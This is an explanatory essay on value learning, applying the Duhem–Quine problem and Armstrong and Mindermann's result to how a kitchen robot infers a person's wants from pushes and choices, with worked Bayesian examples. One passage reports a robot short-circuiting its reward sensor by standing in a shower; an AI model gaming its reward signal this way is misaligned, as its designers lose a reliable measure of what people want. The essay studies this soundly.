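# The Duhem–Quine problem in value learning: what an AI should blame when human feedback surprises it

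## What can be at fault when human feedback surprises an AI?

Reward learning methods infer what a person wants from what the person does. The person may demonstrate a task, push a robot's arm, choose between two answers or give a rating, all of which are called feedback. An AI that learns this way treats feedback as evidence about a reward function, or objective, which scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. To do this, it must make assumptions about which objectives a person might have, how people act on their wants, and what has just happened in front of its sensors. When someone does something that these assumptions together made very improbable, at least one of them is suspect, but the act alone does not show which. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who described it for scientific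 theories in 1906 and 1951.

Suppose a kitchen robot is carrying a cup down from a shelf, and a woman pushes its arm towards the table because she wants the cup to travel low. The robot cannot represent that wish, because its objectives weigh features, which are measurable aspects of an outcome such as the speed of the arm, and height above the table is not one of them. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) opens with a similar case, in which the robot's objectives account for the table only as an obstacle.

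### From a push to a belief

Give the robot two features: how economically its arm moves, and how far the cup stays from a laptop that lies on the table. An objective is then a pair of weights, written θ, and the objective space is the set of all the weights that the robot can consider. The robot begins with a probability for each θ. After the push it multiplies each of these by the probability that a person with objective θ would have pushed like that, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

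P(θ | push) = P(push | θ) × P(θ) / [sum of P(push | θ′) × P(θ′) over every θ′ in the space]

This is Bayes' theorem, and it leaves open where P(push | θ) comes from. That number needs a human model: an assumption about how a person's objective produces their feedback, errors included. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) gives the usual choice as noisy rationality, on which people take better actions with higher probability. The common formula for it is the Boltzmann model,

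P(choice | θ, β) = exp(β × R(choice)) / [sum of exp(β × R(option)) over all the options],

where R is the reward according to θ, and β, the rationality coefficient, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she picks at random. As β grows she comes ever closer to always picking the best.

Suppose the woman can only push the arm down or leave it alone. If she cares only about efficient movement, pushing earns 2 units less reward than leaving the arm alone, because it forces a detour. With β = 1, the model gives the push a probability of exp(−2) / (exp(−2) + exp(0)) = 0.135 / 1.135, or about 12 per cent. If she cares only about the laptop, pushing earns 3 units less, because it brings the cup closer to the machine. The last row below is for someone who wants the cup low, an objective the robot lacks.

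| Objective | Reward of pushing minus reward of leaving alone | P(push) at β = 0 | at β = 1 | at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economical movement | −2 | 50% | 12% | 0.25% |
| Distance from the laptop | −3 | 50% | 4.7% | 0.012% |
| Low cup (outside the space) | +2 | 50% | 88% | 99.8% |

Suppose the robot starts with even odds between its two objectives and assumes β = 3. The probability of the push is then 1 in 400 if the woman cares about economical movement and 1 in 8,000 if she cares about the laptop. Bayes' theorem compares only these two probabilities, so the robot ends up 95 per cent sure that she wants economical movement, even though the push was very unlikely under that objective too. At β = 1 it would have been only 72 per cent sure, so assuming that she is more reliable makes the robot more confident in the wrong conclusion.

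Bobu and colleagues criticize such methods for working out which candidate objective is right without considering whether any of them is. In one of their examples, a person repeatedly corrects a robot arm to keep a mug upright, but the robot's only feature is distance from the table. A learner with a fixed β interprets the corrections as being about that distance, and the arm starts to oscillate.

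### The three suspects

Feedback is surprising, in the sense that matters for this problem, when it is improbable under every objective in the space. Feedback that is improbable under some objectives and not under others is ordinary, and it is what the robot learns from. (When a person can push in thousands of directions every particular push has a tiny probability, so the comparison has to be with the pushes that an objective would favour.) At β = 3 the woman's push qualifies easily. The calculation behind that verdict relied on three claims:

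- F: some objective in the robot's space describes what she wants.
- A: the human model is right, so that she acts on her objective as the Boltzmann formula lays down, with the β that the robot assumes.
- O: the observation assumptions hold. She did what the sensors recorded, she had the options that the robot thinks she had, and she knew what the robot takes her to have known.

In the kitchen F is false, and A and O may be perfectly true. But the robot has only the push to go on, and other stories fit the push as well. Perhaps she does care about the laptop, meant to swing the arm clear of it, and misjudged how a jointed arm would move under her hand. Then F is true and A is in trouble, because a Boltzmann chooser with a high β rarely makes a mistake that costly. Or perhaps she stumbled and grabbed the arm to steady herself. Perhaps a cupboard door blocked the sideways push that she would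 have preferred, or she thought the cup was about to hit a lamp that it would in fact have cleared. In all of these O fails. (Where A stops and O begins is partly bookkeeping, since one could also file the false belief about the lamp under errors of reasoning.)

All three could realistically be at fault. Bobu and colleagues expect that there will always be situations in which a person cares about something the robot does not know about, and they add that a more complex objective space does not guarantee against this. A is even more suspect, because taken literally it is almost certainly false. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, name perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy maximisation as the most common human models, and hold that the real relationship between preferences and behaviour is much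 more complex than any of them. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* acknowledges that a perfect model will realistically never exist, but reports that in its simulated tasks, under suitable conditions, small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the learned reward. A is therefore more useful as the claim that the human model is accurate enough for this feedback, which is harder to judge than whether the model is exactly right.

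Errors in computation can also be at fault. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, applies Duhem's and Quine's point to machine learning in general, and counts approximations and badly fitted parameters as sources of error alongside faulty data and faulty models. Bobu and colleagues could not compute the denominator of the Boltzmann formula exactly for whole demonstrations, so they estimated it from 1,500 sampled trajectories. A bad estimate could make an ordinary movement look strange. Unlike with F or A, engineers can check this estimate without knowing anything about the woman.

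If F, A and O were all true, some objective in the space should have made the push reasonably likely, but none did. Leaving luck aside for now, at least one of the three must be false. There are seven possibilities, since any one, any two, or all three could be false.

### Duhem, Quine and two planets

Duhem made the corresponding point about physics. To get a prediction from a hypothesis, a physicist has to add auxiliary hypotheses, for instance about how the instruments work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Duhem concluded that a failed prediction shows only that there is an error somewhere in the whole group, and never refutes a single hypothesis. Mongin's *Duhemian Themes in Expected Utility Theory* applies this to economists' theory of choice under risk and finds three places where Duhem allowed for error: the primary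 hypotheses under test, the auxiliary hypotheses, and the record of observations. These correspond fairly well to the things the robot could blame. F concerns what the woman wants, which is the thing under investigation; A is the auxiliary hypothesis that connects her wants to something observable; and O covers the record.

Astronomers have met the problem twice, with opposite outcomes. After Uranus was discovered in 1781, its orbit kept departing from the predictions of Newton's theory of gravitation. Those predictions also relied on an auxiliary hypothesis, that the solar system had seven planets. Le Verrier and Adams rejected the auxiliary hypothesis and calculated where an eighth planet would have to be, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune. Mercury's orbit also departed from the theory's predictions, because its perihelion, the point closest to the sun, advanced more than the theory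 allowed. Le Verrier again postulated a planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) recounts that many astronomers reported seeing Vulcan and that Le Verrier died convinced it existed. But Vulcan did not exist, and this time Newton's theory was wrong. Einstein's general relativity accounted for Mercury's motion without an extra planet.

Le Verrier twice explained anomalies in a planet's orbit by proposing an unseen planet and keeping Newton's theory of gravity. This worked for Uranus, where it led to the discovery of Neptune, but failed for Mercury. A robot that always kept its objectives and blamed every unexpected push on human clumsiness would have a similar problem. It would be right when the person slipped, but it would miss any push meant as a correction.

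Quine went further than Duhem. He held that experience tests a person's entire web of beliefs, including logic and mathematics. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street, and then sees none, can drop that belief. They can also revise their beliefs about what brick looks like or where they are standing, or decide that they are hallucinating. If they make drastic enough changes elsewhere, they can keep believing any statement. The book chapter *Underdetermination in Science* describes the difference between Duhem and Quine as one of scope: Duhem argued from cases in physics, and his auxiliaries were other scientific hypotheses, while Quine's ways of saving a belief, such as pleading hallucination or changing the rules of logic, are available in every field of knowledge.

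In reward learning, a single number, β, can rescue any hypothesis about what a person wants. At β = 0 every act is equally likely under every objective, so nothing the woman does can count against any of them. Smith (2002), in *Method in Experiment*, gives a similar example from experimental economics. An experiment tests the hypothesis that people choose the equilibrium of a game, together with the auxiliary hypothesis that the payoffs are large enough to motivate them. When the subjects choose something else, a defender of the theory blames the payoffs, so the experimenter multiplies them and tries again. If the subjects still don't choose the equilibrium, the defender can ask for even larger payoffs, and the theory can never fail. If they do choose it at some multiple of the original payoffs, the theory did not supply that multiple. Likewise, no description of what a person wants implies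 a value for β.

### How much follows from this

The modest claim is that when a set of assumptions is refuted, deductive logic does not identify which of them is false. This is true and, as pure logic, close to trivial. Mongin finds the claim's content in the list of assumptions that might be at fault. The radical claim is that there is no principled way to divide the blame, so any choice of which assumptions to keep is as defensible as any other.

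Larry Laudan, a philosopher of science, complained in 1990 that people argue for weak claims like these and then draw conclusions that only the strong ones would support. It may be psychologically possible to keep a belief whatever happens, but it does not follow that doing so is reasonable. Laudan also argued that the insufficiency of deductive logic alone does not show that logic combined with the ordinary principles of good scientific reasoning is insufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on Quine's behalf that those principles are themselves part of the web of belief and open to revision, so appealing to them assumes some of what is in dispute. This reply has force against anyone who wanted a neutral standard, but it does not establish the radical claim, because principles that are open to revision need not all be equally good. Holism alone does not establish it either.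 As *Underdetermination in Science* points out, one could accept that hypotheses can be tested only in groups and still hope to test whole groups until a single one survives.

Duhem never made the radical claim. He thought physicists do settle such cases, by what he called good sense. Biot kept patching the theory that light consists of particles for years. He gave it up after Foucault showed that light travels faster in air than in water, although further patches were logically possible. Mongin takes the lesson to be that arguments accumulate on one side over time until holding out becomes unreasonable. An AI has no good sense unless its designers supply a substitute. The obvious candidate is probability theory, which, in Gershman's account, distributes blame by degrees.

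### Where the parallel is imperfect

Newton's theory predicted a definite position for Uranus, but the Boltzmann model gives only probabilities for what the woman will do, and at any finite β no option has a probability of zero. Her push therefore doesn't strictly refute anything, since F, A and O may all be true and she may have done something that had a 1-in-400 chance. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) notes that researchers often treat a choice that inverts a person's expected preference as a noisy observation, without examining it in detail from the person's side.

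Repeated surprises are harder to attribute to chance. Three such pushes, if they were independent, would be a one-in-66-million event. But independence is an assumption of the human model, and someone who misjudges the arm in the same way every time violates it. Bobu and colleagues also warn of the opposite mistake, in which a missing feature is taken for slight noise. A rich objective space will often contain an objective that explains any one input tolerably well, so the mistake can go unnoticed until there is so much feedback that no single objective fits it all.

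The robot has another advantage over Le Verrier, because it can ask the woman whether she meant to lower the cup, or offer her further choices and watch what she does. Experimental economists can also run further tests, and their record is fairly encouraging. By Smith's account, they seldom settle by argument whether the theory or the test was at fault. They run another experiment, and in time they build up practical knowledge of what goes wrong. *The Duhem-Quine thesis and experimental economics* likewise examines the strategy of using a series of experiments to narrow down the source of a failed prediction. But the woman's answer is also feedback, and to interpret it the robot needs a model of how she answers questions and has to assume that she understood this one. Smith remarks that experimenters usually judge whether subjects have understood the instructions by whether they give the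 answers the experimenter wants, which is a weak test of understanding.

The largest difference is that the robot's main auxiliary hypothesis is about the person it serves. Blaming the wrong hypothesis can therefore affect her, whereas the astronomers' mistake had no effect on Mercury. If the robot wrongly blames A, it treats the woman's wish as a slip and keeps carrying the cup high while she pushes. If it wrongly blames F, it treats a slip as a wish and starts looking for a value she does not hold. The auxiliary is also unusually hard to test separately. An astronomer who distrusts a telescope can check its optics by pointing it at something familiar, without relying on Newton's theory. To check A in the same way, the robot would have to compare what the woman does with what she wants, but what she wants is what it is trying to learn.

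## Can behaviour alone show whether a person's values or their reasoning explain what they did?

The kitchen robot sees what the woman does but not what she wants, and it cannot work out what she wants by watching alone. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that an AI that could predict everything a person will ever do could still attribute any reward function to that person, as long as it was free to assume anything about how the person reasons. They also argued that a preference for simple explanations does not help. The first claim has a two-line proof, but the second depends partly on a conjecture, which has attracted most of the criticism.

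### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, which is what the person does in every situation. The planner includes all of the person's skill, bias and clumsiness, so it is a kind of human model. Unlike the Boltzmann model, it returns one action for each situation.

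A pair (p, R), where p is how someone reasons and R is what they want, is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. This means that someone with those wants who reasoned in that way would do exactly what this person does. Suppose the robot knows the complete policy of a woman who always moves the cup low. In the most obvious compatible pair, she likes the cup to be low and is fairly good at getting what she likes.

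The first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. For the woman's policy, one such planner ignores the reward function it is given and always returns what she actually does. Given a reward function that favours high cups, it still returns the policy of moving cups low. It returns the same policy for every other reward function, so her behaviour rules none of them out.

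The other half of the theorem is that any planner able to produce her policy does so from some reward function. This is true by definition, but it helps show that behaviour can rule out some planners, such as one on which people never touch the robot whatever they want, but cannot rule out any reward function.

Reward inference was already known to be ambiguous in milder ways. Doubling every reward leaves the best action unchanged, which is harmless because the order of preference stays the same. A perfectly rational person might also act the same way under two objectives in one kitchen, but an observer can tell those objectives apart by watching the person in enough different kitchens. More kitchens do not remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because they only add entries to the policy, and the planner that ignores its input can return the longer policy too.

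### Three degenerate explanations of a low cup

Some compatible pairs are absurd and also very easy to construct. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate, and build three from the policy itself:

- The indifferent planner with zero reward. The planner returns π for any input, and the reward is 0 for everything.
- The greedy planner with the reward function Rπ. This reward is 1 for whatever the person would in fact do in a situation and 0 for anything else. The greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, so it picks what she does.
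- The anti-greedy planner with −Rπ. The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for what she does and 0 otherwise, so the result is again what she does.

The last of these uses a method that works for any planner p. Define −p as the planner that flips the sign of its input and then proceeds as p would, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Feeding −R to −p flips the sign twice and gives p(R). So for every compatible pair, including the sensible one, there is another compatible pair with the opposite reward function.

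| Pair | Her wants | Her reasoning | What a robot would do to maximise this reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Low cups | Fairly competent, with slips | Carry cups low |
| Indifferent, zero reward | Nothing | Moves cups low whatever she wants | Anything, since all outcomes score the same |
| Greedy, Rπ | To do exactly what she does | Flawless | Do what she would do, slips included |
| Anti-greedy, −Rπ | To avoid everything she does | Always picks the worst action | Anything that she would not do |
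| Sensible, both signs flipped | High cups | Works against her own wants | Carry cups high |

All five rows predict exactly the same behaviour from her but recommend very different behaviour to the robot. The greedy and indifferent pairs also explain a surprising push in opposite ways. Under the greedy pair she never errs, so every push and every stumble expresses a wish, whereas under the indifferent pair no push expresses anything. The indifferent pair resembles the Boltzmann model with β set to 0, except that a β of 0 predicts her choices badly and the indifferent planner predicts them perfectly. Accurate prediction is therefore no sign that a learner has correctly separated what she wants from her errors.

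### How much a wrong choice can cost

Regret, the usual measure of such a mistake, is how much less reward the robot obtains than it could have obtained had it known the true reward function. For a bound on regret, Armstrong and Mindermann rely on *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies an AI whose reward signal may be wrong. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. Everitt and colleagues proved that if the true reward function could be anything and the corruption could take any form, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

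To see how the proof works, suppose the robot has to carry ten cups and earns 1 for each cup it carries low and 0 for each it carries high. The opposite reward function gives 1 for high and 0 for low. The robot's regret is how far its total falls short of the best possible total. If it carries seven cups low, its regret is three under the first function and seven under the second. However it behaves, the two regrets sum to ten, so the larger is at least five, which is half the worst possible regret. The robot can't tell from its evidence which function is true, because for any form of corruption that would produce this evidence from the first function, another form would produce the same evidence from the second. The general proof replaces ten with the gap between the best and worst totals available.

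In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, the woman's planner takes the place of the faulty sensor, since it turns the ideal policy for her reward function into the imperfect one she follows. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, thought this transfer added little to what Everitt and colleagues had shown, which seems fair. The bound is also easy to overrate, because it concerns the worst reward function, however far-fetched. If the robot had grounds for giving the opposite function a probability of one in a million, it could carry all ten cups low and expect to lose a hundred-thousandth of a cup's worth of reward. Simplicity is the natural candidate for such grounds.

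### Why simplicity does not pick out the sensible pair

Theorems of this kind, called No Free Lunch theorems, show that a learner must make assumptions to learn anything. Assuming that simpler hypotheses are more probable is usually enough. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a hypothesis's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in that program.

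Their argument starts from the fact that no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy, because applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy and takes only one short instruction. But the degenerate pairs are hardly longer than that program. The indifferent pair contains the program for the policy, an instruction to ignore the input, and a reward function that always returns 0. The greedy pair contains the same program, a test for whether the policy would take a given action, and a short loop that finds the highest score.

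If these conversions never add more than 200 bits, all three degenerate pairs lie within 200 bits of the shortest compatible pair, even if the woman's policy takes a billion bits to describe. If the sensible pair needs several thousand bits more than the shortest pair, because it has to describe what she wants and how she falls short of it, a simplicity prior will overwhelmingly favour the degenerate pairs. Flipping both signs in the sensible pair adds only about two minus signs to its description.

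Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Limiting only the reward function's complexity favours the indifferent pair, whose reward function is as simple as possible, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the greedy pair. Penalising running time as well as length counts against the greedy planner, which wastefully consults the policy once for every available action. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that the indifferent pair still counts as simple under this measure without any changes, and that the other two do if planners may read a reward function's source code. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs but allows mixtures, such as one that treats the woman as indifferent in half of all situations and as greedy in the rest.

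### Testing the premises

Assuming that the AI knows the woman's entire policy is unrealistic, but it makes the AI's task easier, since any pair that fits everything she would ever do also fits the forty pushes that a real robot has seen. A real observer may also not know what she believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, asked what an observer can infer about an AI system after assuming that it is competent and chooses optimally by its own picture of the world. In one of their examples, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. Two different pictures of the world match everything an observer could see, but once a second drug fixes the patients' blood pressure, the first treatment is better under one picture and the second is better under the other. Their subject is people watching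 AI systems, but the reasoning should carry over to an AI watching a person, so ignorance of the woman's beliefs would leave some ambiguity even if her planning were perfect.

A more serious weakness is that Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their claim is false in some languages, since a language could use the single symbol 0 as its name for the sensible pair. They restrict the argument to "reasonable" languages, in which the conversions above are short, and admit that what makes a language reasonable is an open problem. The NIPS reviewer wanted an upper bound on the constant involved, because the number of pairs that count as "among the simplest" grows exponentially with it. For the degenerate pairs, the problem seems manageable, because the conversions take a few lines in any ordinary language and a human policy is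 enormous. A designer could deliberately pick a language in which human psychology is short to describe, but that would mean adding knowledge of people by hand.

The constant matters more for the twin with flipped signs. Under a simplicity prior, a difference of twenty bits, though small next to a billion, amounts to odds of a million to one. If the sensible pair were the shortest of all and flipping the signs added twenty bits, the prior would strongly favour the right answer. But it is doubtful that flipping the signs reliably adds that much, because "choose the highest score" and "choose the lowest score" are about equally long, and so are a list of scores and the same list with the signs changed. Whether the robot concluded that the woman likes low cups or hates them could depend on which of two operations is shorter in its programming language.

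### The conjecture about complexity

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the reasonable pair is longer than the degenerate ones, and their reasons are mostly qualitative. A reasonable pair is one that agrees with human judgements about what is rational, and it has to contain a great deal of detail. They cite an experiment by Ariely and colleagues in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable planner has to include this bias, called anchoring, and its size for each kind of product, which seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of rationality also vary. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people change their views about what is rational when someone argues with them. Finally, philosophers and economists have looked for a simple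 way to infer people's wants from their behaviour, and none has succeeded.

Critics reply that these reasons show only that the sensible pair is complex. The argument works only if that pair is more complex than the shortest program for the policy, and that program must be complex too. Perhaps the shortest way to compute what the woman does is to simulate somebody who wants certain things and reasons about them imperfectly. The degenerate pairs would then contain the sensible pair plus a few extra instructions, and a simplicity prior would slightly favour the sensible pair.

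The critics add that the same reasoning would imply that simplicity is useless for finding laws of nature, which few people believe. A physicist explains the history of the universe by laws and initial conditions. One could instead posit an empty beginning and a single law that lists every event, and this "degenerate" physics would be barely longer than the shortest program for the history.

There is a partial answer to this. One can use a sensible pair to calculate how far the woman falls short of her own goals in every situation, whereas the degenerate pairs give the same trivial answer at every step. The sensible pair therefore contains a large table of errors in addition to the policy. If no short program can produce that table from the policy, the sensible pair must be longer than the degenerate ones. The NIPS reviewer at first called a version of this assumption strong and unjustified,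 but raised the paper's score after reading Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation. The critics can still say that if the shortest program for the policy already uses wants and errors to produce her behaviour, the table adds no length.

The unsettled question is whether the most compact description of human behaviour separates values from reasoning. The critics' hypothesis makes a strong assumption, that the brain, or at least its most compact description, divides where people distinguish between wanting something and going about it badly. A description with a dozen interacting parts seems at least as likely, and somebody would still have to decide which parts count as the person's wants. The parallel with physics is also weaker here. Any division compatible with the evidence is enough to predict events, but the robot needs the right one because it is supposed to serve the person's wants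 and improve on her errors.

### Words and brains as evidence

Even if the woman told the robot that she likes the cup low, every pair in the table would predict her exact words, because her answers are feedback too and her policy already includes them. On the indifferent pair, she would say this whatever she wanted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists the difficulty of identifying rewards as a drawback of learning from demonstrations, as opposed to interactive feedback. But Theorem 1 applies to both, since a rating or a choice between two answers is also an action.

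Observing how a person's brain reaches a decision can give the AI evidence that behaviour doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that only one unlikely holding could beat. Alice calls, perhaps because she wants the money and thinks her hand is better, or perhaps because she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him and takes his confidence as a sign that he will win. The two reward functions are exact opposites. Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure might see that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above a half, which points to money. If it instead estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when the chance is below a half, that points to flattering Bob. This works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really is one, and the brain itself doesn't supply that label.

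Even a full and correct description of an agent's mechanism may not show whether its values or its reasoning explain what it did. The forum post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent that presses one button when a switch is off and a second button when an outsider has turned the switch on. Although nothing about the agent is hidden, its behaviour has several possible explanations. It could like the first button and be coerced whenever the switch is on, or it could like the second and be free only then. The switch might instead change what it enjoys.

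In a short talk on the result, Armstrong made a similar point with a diagram of an agent in which knowledge and preferences both feed into action. Without their labels, the two boxes are interchangeable. Daniel Filan objected in the discussion that a preference is more than just anything in the head that affects decisions. For example, someone who prefers a thing is more inclined to choose it. Armstrong agreed that a richer notion is necessary, but replied that each such addition rules out many possibilities and still leaves far too many. Filan's objection seems right about how people ordinarily talk about preferences, and it explains why the degenerate pairs look silly. But the richer notion is itself a set of assumptions about planners and rewards that the observer brings to the evidence.

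The same applies to attempts to exclude Rπ on the grounds that it only restates the behaviour it is supposed to explain. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) define a measure of goal-directedness relative to a known utility function or a class of candidates. Somebody has to choose that class, and leaving Rπ out of it is a judgement about what people might want.

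### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs assumptions about what sort of thing people want and what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone cannot supply. They call these normative assumptions and compare the problem with David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is". The comparison is loose, since what the woman wants is a fact about her, even if a hidden one. In practice, though, people constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and these judgements often agree. Because the theorem applies to people as well, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions of this kind.

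Designers often add such assumptions without noticing. Armstrong gives the example of a programmer whose clickbait filter removes an article that it should have kept. The programmer calls this a bug and patches it. According to Armstrong, the patch inserts the programmer's own values, and it works tolerably well because people's values are similar. One of the NIPS reviewers complained that the ambiguity of rewards is well known and that existing methods perform well enough in spite of it. Existing methods do perform well enough on many tasks, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. But their success depends on assumptions that happen to be roughly true of the people and tasks involved, such as that people mostly choose better options more often. The theorem does not establish which assumptions or further data would be enough to separate values from errors.

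### What follows for blame

Take two pairs that both fit the woman's policy. Each gives that policy a probability of 1, so Bayes' theorem leaves the odds between them where they were:

P(pair 1 | π) / P(pair 2 | π) = P(pair 1) / P(pair 2)

Her behaviour rules out the pairs of planner and reward function that do not fit it, but does not rank the rest. If one surviving pair attributes the push to her values and another attributes it to her reasoning, which one the robot favours depends entirely on its prior beliefs. If there are finitely many policies and reward functions, and the robot treats every planner as equally likely whatever she wants, then her behaviour is equally probable under every reward function, and watching her teaches the robot nothing about what she wants.

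Such a robot would never face the puzzle of the surprising push in the first place, because some pair in its collection would always have predicted it. The robot in the kitchen was surprised only because it considered two objectives and trusted the Boltzmann model with β = 3. With that human model held fixed, the blame for a surprise falls on the objective space. If the robot holds the objectives fixed instead, the blame falls on the human model. With both planner and reward free, no feedback can count against one rather than the other. (All of this takes the robot's observations for granted, and doubting those as well would only add more ways to explain the push.)

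## What extra assumptions or data would separate values from errors?

A robot that may assume anything about how the woman reasons learns nothing about what she wants, so its designers have to restrict its assumptions. They can assume, for instance, that she is a Boltzmann chooser. They can also collect data that her behaviour in the kitchen does not provide, such as what she expected to happen or how she acts in tasks with a known goal.

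### Fixing the human model

Most reward learning fixes the human model and solves for the reward function. This excludes the degenerate planners, because a Boltzmann chooser with a positive β neither ignores reward nor acts against it. A milder ambiguity remains, apart from the harmless one about scale.

It arises because people plan ahead. Suppose a reward counts for γ times as much if it comes one step later, where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one can then choose any number h for each situation and rewrite the reward function without changing which behaviour is best:

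new reward = old reward + γ × h(next situation) − h(present situation)

This is called potential-based shaping. Say the woman is moving a cup from the shelf to the table, with γ = 0.9. She earns 10 for putting the cup on the table and nothing for anything else. Going straight to the table is worth 10, and stopping at the counter first is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. In this example, h is 20 for the counter and 0 for the shelf and the table.

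| Action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Shelf to table | 10 | 10 |
| Shelf to counter | 0 | 0.9 × 20 = 18 |
| Counter to table | 10 | 10 − 20 = −10 |
| Leave the cup on the counter | 0 | 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2 |

A person with the shaped rewards would behave just like the original one, even though those rewards seem to describe someone who loves putting cups on the counter and hates taking them off. This is because the route through the counter is still worth 18 + 0.9 × (−10) = 9. The same holds for Boltzmann choosers who plan ahead, because shaping changes the value of every option in a given situation by the same amount, and only the differences between options affect the choice.

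*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) works out the full set of reward functions that lead to a given behaviour under a model of this kind. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) does so for several types of feedback, including demonstrations and comparisons between two courses of action, and analyses how the ambiguity affects later uses of the learned reward. The effect depends heavily on the use, so feedback that is ample for imitating someone can be far too little for planning in a new environment. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) measures the effect as the worst loss a learner could suffer, given that any reward function consistent with the feedback might be the true one.

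In the kitchen, the shaped function is harmless as long as nothing changes. Then a child moves in and starts putting every cup left on the counter back on the shelf. A robot with the original rewards carries the cup straight to the table. A robot that has learned the shaped rewards as fixed scores for actions still earns 18 for each trip to the counter, so it puts the cup there again and again, for a discounted total of 180.

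The child also makes it possible to tell the two functions apart, because an observer will see that the woman does not keep putting cups on the counter in the changed kitchen. Cao and colleagues proved that behaviour from the same reward function under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, fixes the rewards up to a constant. (In a task that never ends, adding 5 to every reward does not change behaviour.) *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that identification fails, even with two different environments, if shaping the rewards with one set of h values in the first and another set in the second can produce the same function. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also considers two people who share an environment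 and a reward function and differ only in patience.

All these results assume that the human model is right. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A learner whose human model allows for impatience but not for bad forecasts might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. More data of the same kind may not expose the mistake. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that any behaviour in which every action has a nonzero probability fits the standard noisy model under some reward function. If the learner may consider every reward function, no such behaviour can contradict its human model, and it will attribute all the student's errors to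 preferences.

### Normalising, as economists do

Economists have worked on the same problem since the 1980s, calling it dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows how closely their approach agrees with inverse reinforcement learning. In the economists' model, a person has a reward function, beliefs about what each action leads to, a discount factor and temporary tastes that the observer cannot see. If these tastes follow one particular distribution, the choice probabilities take exactly the Boltzmann form.

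Despite this agreement, economists and reward learning researchers often interpret the randomness differently, which affects what to blame for an unusual push. In the economists' version, the person always picks the best option given their taste at that moment, so an unusual push expresses a momentary wish. Reward learning researchers often treat the same randomness as error. Because the formula is identical, no number of pushes could show which interpretation is right.

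Behaviour supplies too few numbers to determine the rewards. If the woman pushes the arm 88 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves it alone, the logarithm of the odds is 2, so with β = 1 pushing is worth 2 more to her than leaving it alone. The observer learns only that difference, not the two values. In a kitchen with 50 situations and 4 actions in each, behaviour yields 150 independent numbers, but the reward function has 200 unknowns. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, analysed how far behaviour falls short of identifying the rewards in such models. The usual remedy is to fix the discount factor and the distribution of tastes, assume that people's beliefs are accurate, and assign a reward to one anchor action in every situation, often doing nothing. The anchors remove 50 unknowns, so one can solve for the remaining 150.

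In the cup example, the anchor might be that leaving a cup where it stands earns 0. This excludes the shaped function, which gives −2 for leaving it on the counter. If the woman does mind a cup on the counter, and the shaped function is really hers, the anchor excludes her true reward function. The fitted model still predicts everything she does, so the mistake stays hidden until the child arrives. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous". They add that setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of its probability always fits behaviour perfectly. That reward function is similar to the one that values whatever she does.

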